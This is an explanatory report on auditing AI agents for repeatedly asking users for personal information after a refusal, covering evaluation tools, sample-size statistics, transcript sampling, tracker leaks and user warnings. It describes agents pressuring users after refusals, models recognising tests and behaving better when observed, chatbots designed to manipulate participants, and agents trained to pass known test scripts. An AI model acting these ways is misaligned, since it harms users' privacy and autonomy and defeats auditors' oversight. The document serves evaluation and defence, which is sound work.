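The long continuation in step 3 is important because an agent may stop asking after a refusal and start again later. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, but it recommended help again in 76% of conversations after the subject changed. That may well be good practice with a suicidal user. But if an insurance adviser returned to questions about income in the same way, an auditor who ended the test at the first reply without a request would give the adviser a nearly perfect score.

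The version without a collection goal shows how much of the asking comes from the operator's instructions. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present a tool that generates many scenarios to measure how often a model shows one behaviour. To test it, they instructed models to adopt ten odd habits and compared them with the same models uninstructed. The tool distinguished the two for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Similarly, if an adviser re-asks as often without a collection goal as with one, rewriting the operator's prompt may not help much.

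Simulated users need guidance to make conversations comparable. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave their simulated users objectives for particular turns, such as mentioning a deadline. When they repeated conversations, coverage of the planned objectives differed 6.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% without this guidance. Experts rated 81.4% of a sample of conversations as somewhat or very realistic. But these users were designed to pressure the model, and a test of re-asking must leave the agent free to pressure the user. The conversations also lasted at most six turns, which is too short to catch an agent that returns to a question later.

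### Do existing tools test re-asking?

The main tools for finding manipulative chatbot behaviour don't include a ready-made test of whether an agent asks again after a refusal. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts for *DarkBench* to test for six patterns, including flattery and pretending to be human. They collected one response to each prompt, so the user never had a chance to refuse. They mention that nagging could appear in apps that send push notifications, but they don't test for it.

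Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, is more flexible. An auditor model plays the user, and a judge model scores the conversation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions, with a default limit of 30 turns. The default dimensions in Petri's *Scorer* include unprompted emotional manipulation, which might catch "I'd hate for your family to miss out", but none is specifically for asking again after a refusal. Another default dimension is "stuck in loops", so the judge might record an agent's repeated requests as a sign that the conversation got stuck.

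Bloom now runs on Petri's framework. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* has no built-in behaviour for re-asking, although it has one that involves steering users towards an emotional bond. An auditor can add a behaviour by describing it in a few sentences, and can fix the opening of the agent's system prompt so that the auditor model can't reword it. This makes it easy to test the same users with different operator instructions. The auditor would need to raise the default limit of 15 turns.

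Both tools score behaviour from 1 to 10, but testing a persistence limit requires counting how often the agent asks again after a refusal. Gupta and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 40 transcripts and found a rank correlation of 0.86, with the best agreement at the two ends of the scale. A second polite request would probably fall in the middle, where the judge is less reliable. If the judge were asked to list each repeated request with the refusal before it, people could check the list.

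### How many refusals are enough?

Suppose the adviser accepts all 300 refusals in a test. If its true chance of asking again is *p* and the refusals are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is *(1 − p)^300*. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01*

The agent could therefore still ask again after about 1% of refusals, or at least 10,000 times per million refusals. Dividing 3 by the number of refusals in the test gives nearly the same rate.

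| Refusals tested, with no violations | Highest compatible rate | Violations per million refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If only 100 of the 300 refusals are indirect, the limit for indirect refusals is 3%, and agents are probably most likely to miss that kind. Each kind of refusal therefore needs a large enough sample of its own.

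An auditor learns more from adding new scripts than from repeating old ones, because an agent that handles a script well once will probably do so again. The design effect from survey research gives a rough correction. For 30 scripts run ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 300 refusals then count as about 55 independent ones, and the highest failure rate compatible with the results rises to more than 5%.

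The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every re-ask. If it catches only 80%, the limit for 300 independent refusals rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If it wrongly flags 1% of the agent's responses to refusals, the auditor should expect about three false alarms, which the human checkers can dismiss.

### Agents that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real customers. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers rewrote unrealistic scenarios and added a program that makes the auditor model redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The researchers focused on suspicions that a model states in its reasoning, and had no firm evidence about unstated ones.

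Declining to give an income is ordinary, so a test of whether an agent keeps asking should be easier to disguise than one that offers a model the chance to commit blackmail. A user who refuses ten times in nearly the same words and then asks about medieval castles would give the test away. Auditors could make it less obvious by varying the wording and having some users leave after the second or third request.

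An auditor can also make the test more realistic by running it on the actual product. Anthropic describes an add-on to Petri called Dish, which uses a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Dish is best for testing deployed coding agents, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, so an auditor of an insurance chatbot would probably have to ask the operator for a working copy of the live system.

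Such access matters because Nepal and colleagues tested their chatbots without system prompts, and acknowledge that consumer apps may add instructions that change the results. An outsider who tests only the underlying model learns little about an adviser whose operator has told it to get the user's income before giving advice. Who controls the test also matters. Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026 so that people would see the tool's results as neutral, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

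### Checking agents in use

Even a realistic test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Other methods show what happens with real customers, but each requires different access and misses different things.

| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | Measuring rates and comparing instructions | May not resemble real use | A copy of the live agent |
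| Transcript sampling | Seeing how the agent treats real refusals | Exposes private conversations | The operator's records |
| User survey | Finding regret and discomfort | People overlook friendly pressure | A way to contact users |
| Complaints | Finding blunt pressure | Most people don't complain | Complaint records |
| Mystery users | Checking the public product without warning | Slow, so samples are small | An ordinary account |
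| Data-flow audit | Finding other companies that receive the data | Misses transfers between servers | An ordinary account and monitoring software |

If one in ten users declines to state their income, an auditor needs about 3,000 transcripts to find 300 refusals. Software could search for likely refusals, but it would miss some indirect ones, so the auditor should also read a random sample of the remaining transcripts. The auditor should select both sets of transcripts, because an operator could leave out the worst conversations.

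Reading transcripts itself reduces users' privacy. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) limited this by using chats that people had donated with explicit consent. The chats are kept on secure university servers and will be deleted within three years of the study's end. The study also used each company's own models to grade its chats, to avoid sending them elsewhere. However, donors are probably less concerned about privacy than the average user, so their chats may contain fewer refusals.

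Another option is to run the grader on the operator's computers and give the auditor only the agent's messages around each refusal, with the user's details masked. The auditor would then have to rely on the operator's records, but could check them by having some mystery users, who pose as customers, refuse questions and then seeing whether those conversations appear in the records. At ten minutes each, 300 such conversations would take 50 hours. Mystery users should stop before submitting an official application, since their details are invented.

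Surveys and complaints are less intrusive but probably undercount pressure. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot designed to manipulate them at certain points. Participants could flag manipulative messages, but 80% flagged none. They flagged only 4% of the messages that flattered or excessively agreed with them, although they followed the chatbot's recommendations most often (77%) when it used this tactic. Surveys are still useful for learning whether people regret what they disclosed, which a transcript can't show.

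### Where the answers go

An agent could respect every refusal and still mislead users about who receives their answers. In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues examined the websites of 42 chat platforms, including 17 for health, legal or educational questions (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Twenty-one leaked conversation titles to third-party trackers (companies that collect data for purposes such as advertising and analytics), and nine leaked users' prompts word for word.

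On general-purpose platforms, the researchers opened an account, asked about the weather in a city, and then asked in a new chat for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. They switched between the two chats while recording all the browser's outgoing traffic, which they searched for the prompts and the titles the platform had given the chats. A modified browser then showed which user action had triggered each transmission.

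Trackers often read a page's title, which on a chat platform can summarize what the user has just asked. Of the 13 general-purpose platforms that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also exposed the user's email address to trackers, so a tracker could link the question to a particular person.

Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request, so their results may not apply to people who decline. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues found that some trackers became active only after users accepted non-essential cookies. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps they tested disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies.

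To test the insurance adviser, an auditor could enter a distinctive income and search the browser's outgoing traffic for it. If the agent had promised to use the figure only for a subsidy estimate but the figure reached an advertiser, the auditor would count the agent's stated reason as false. Finding no such traffic wouldn't prove that the agent's promise was true, because the insurer could still pass the figure on from its own servers, which the auditor can't observe from the browser.

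### Warnings during the conversation

Monitoring software can also warn users before they act. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' AI Watchdog runs in the browser, separately from the chatbot. When it alerted people as soon as it detected manipulation, they followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% without the tool. Making people type a response to the alert didn't clearly help (63.0%), and neither did teaching them about manipulation beforehand.

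The experiment didn't include repeated requests for personal information, so such alerts might work differently for them. Someone asked for their income a third time already knows that the agent has asked before, so a message such as "You can get a quote without answering this" might be more useful than a warning about manipulation.

Other tools check what the user is about to send. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes a set of nearly 250,000 real queries, with more than 150,000 phrases marked as revealing something private. Researchers used the set to train small models that could run on a phone or laptop and warn people before they press send. This preliminary work tests whether the models detect private details, but not whether people heed the warnings.

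With the user's permission, a tool on their device could also count the re-asks in a conversation and send auditors only the total, so nobody else would have to read the transcript.

### Testing again after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the agent tested. Nepal and colleagues compared two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and each newer version recommended help fewer times after refusals. In the two OpenAI pairs, the average fell by about half. An update could also make an agent more persistent, as the pre-tests with GPT-5 as an interviewer suggested.

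The auditor should repeat the test whenever the operator changes the model, the system prompt or what the agent remembers between conversations. Automated tests make this practical. Nepal and colleagues ran all 900 conversations with six newly released chatbots on a single day. Using the same scripts each time makes the versions comparable, but a developer who knows the scripts could train the agent to pass them, so each round should also include refusals the developer hasn't seen.
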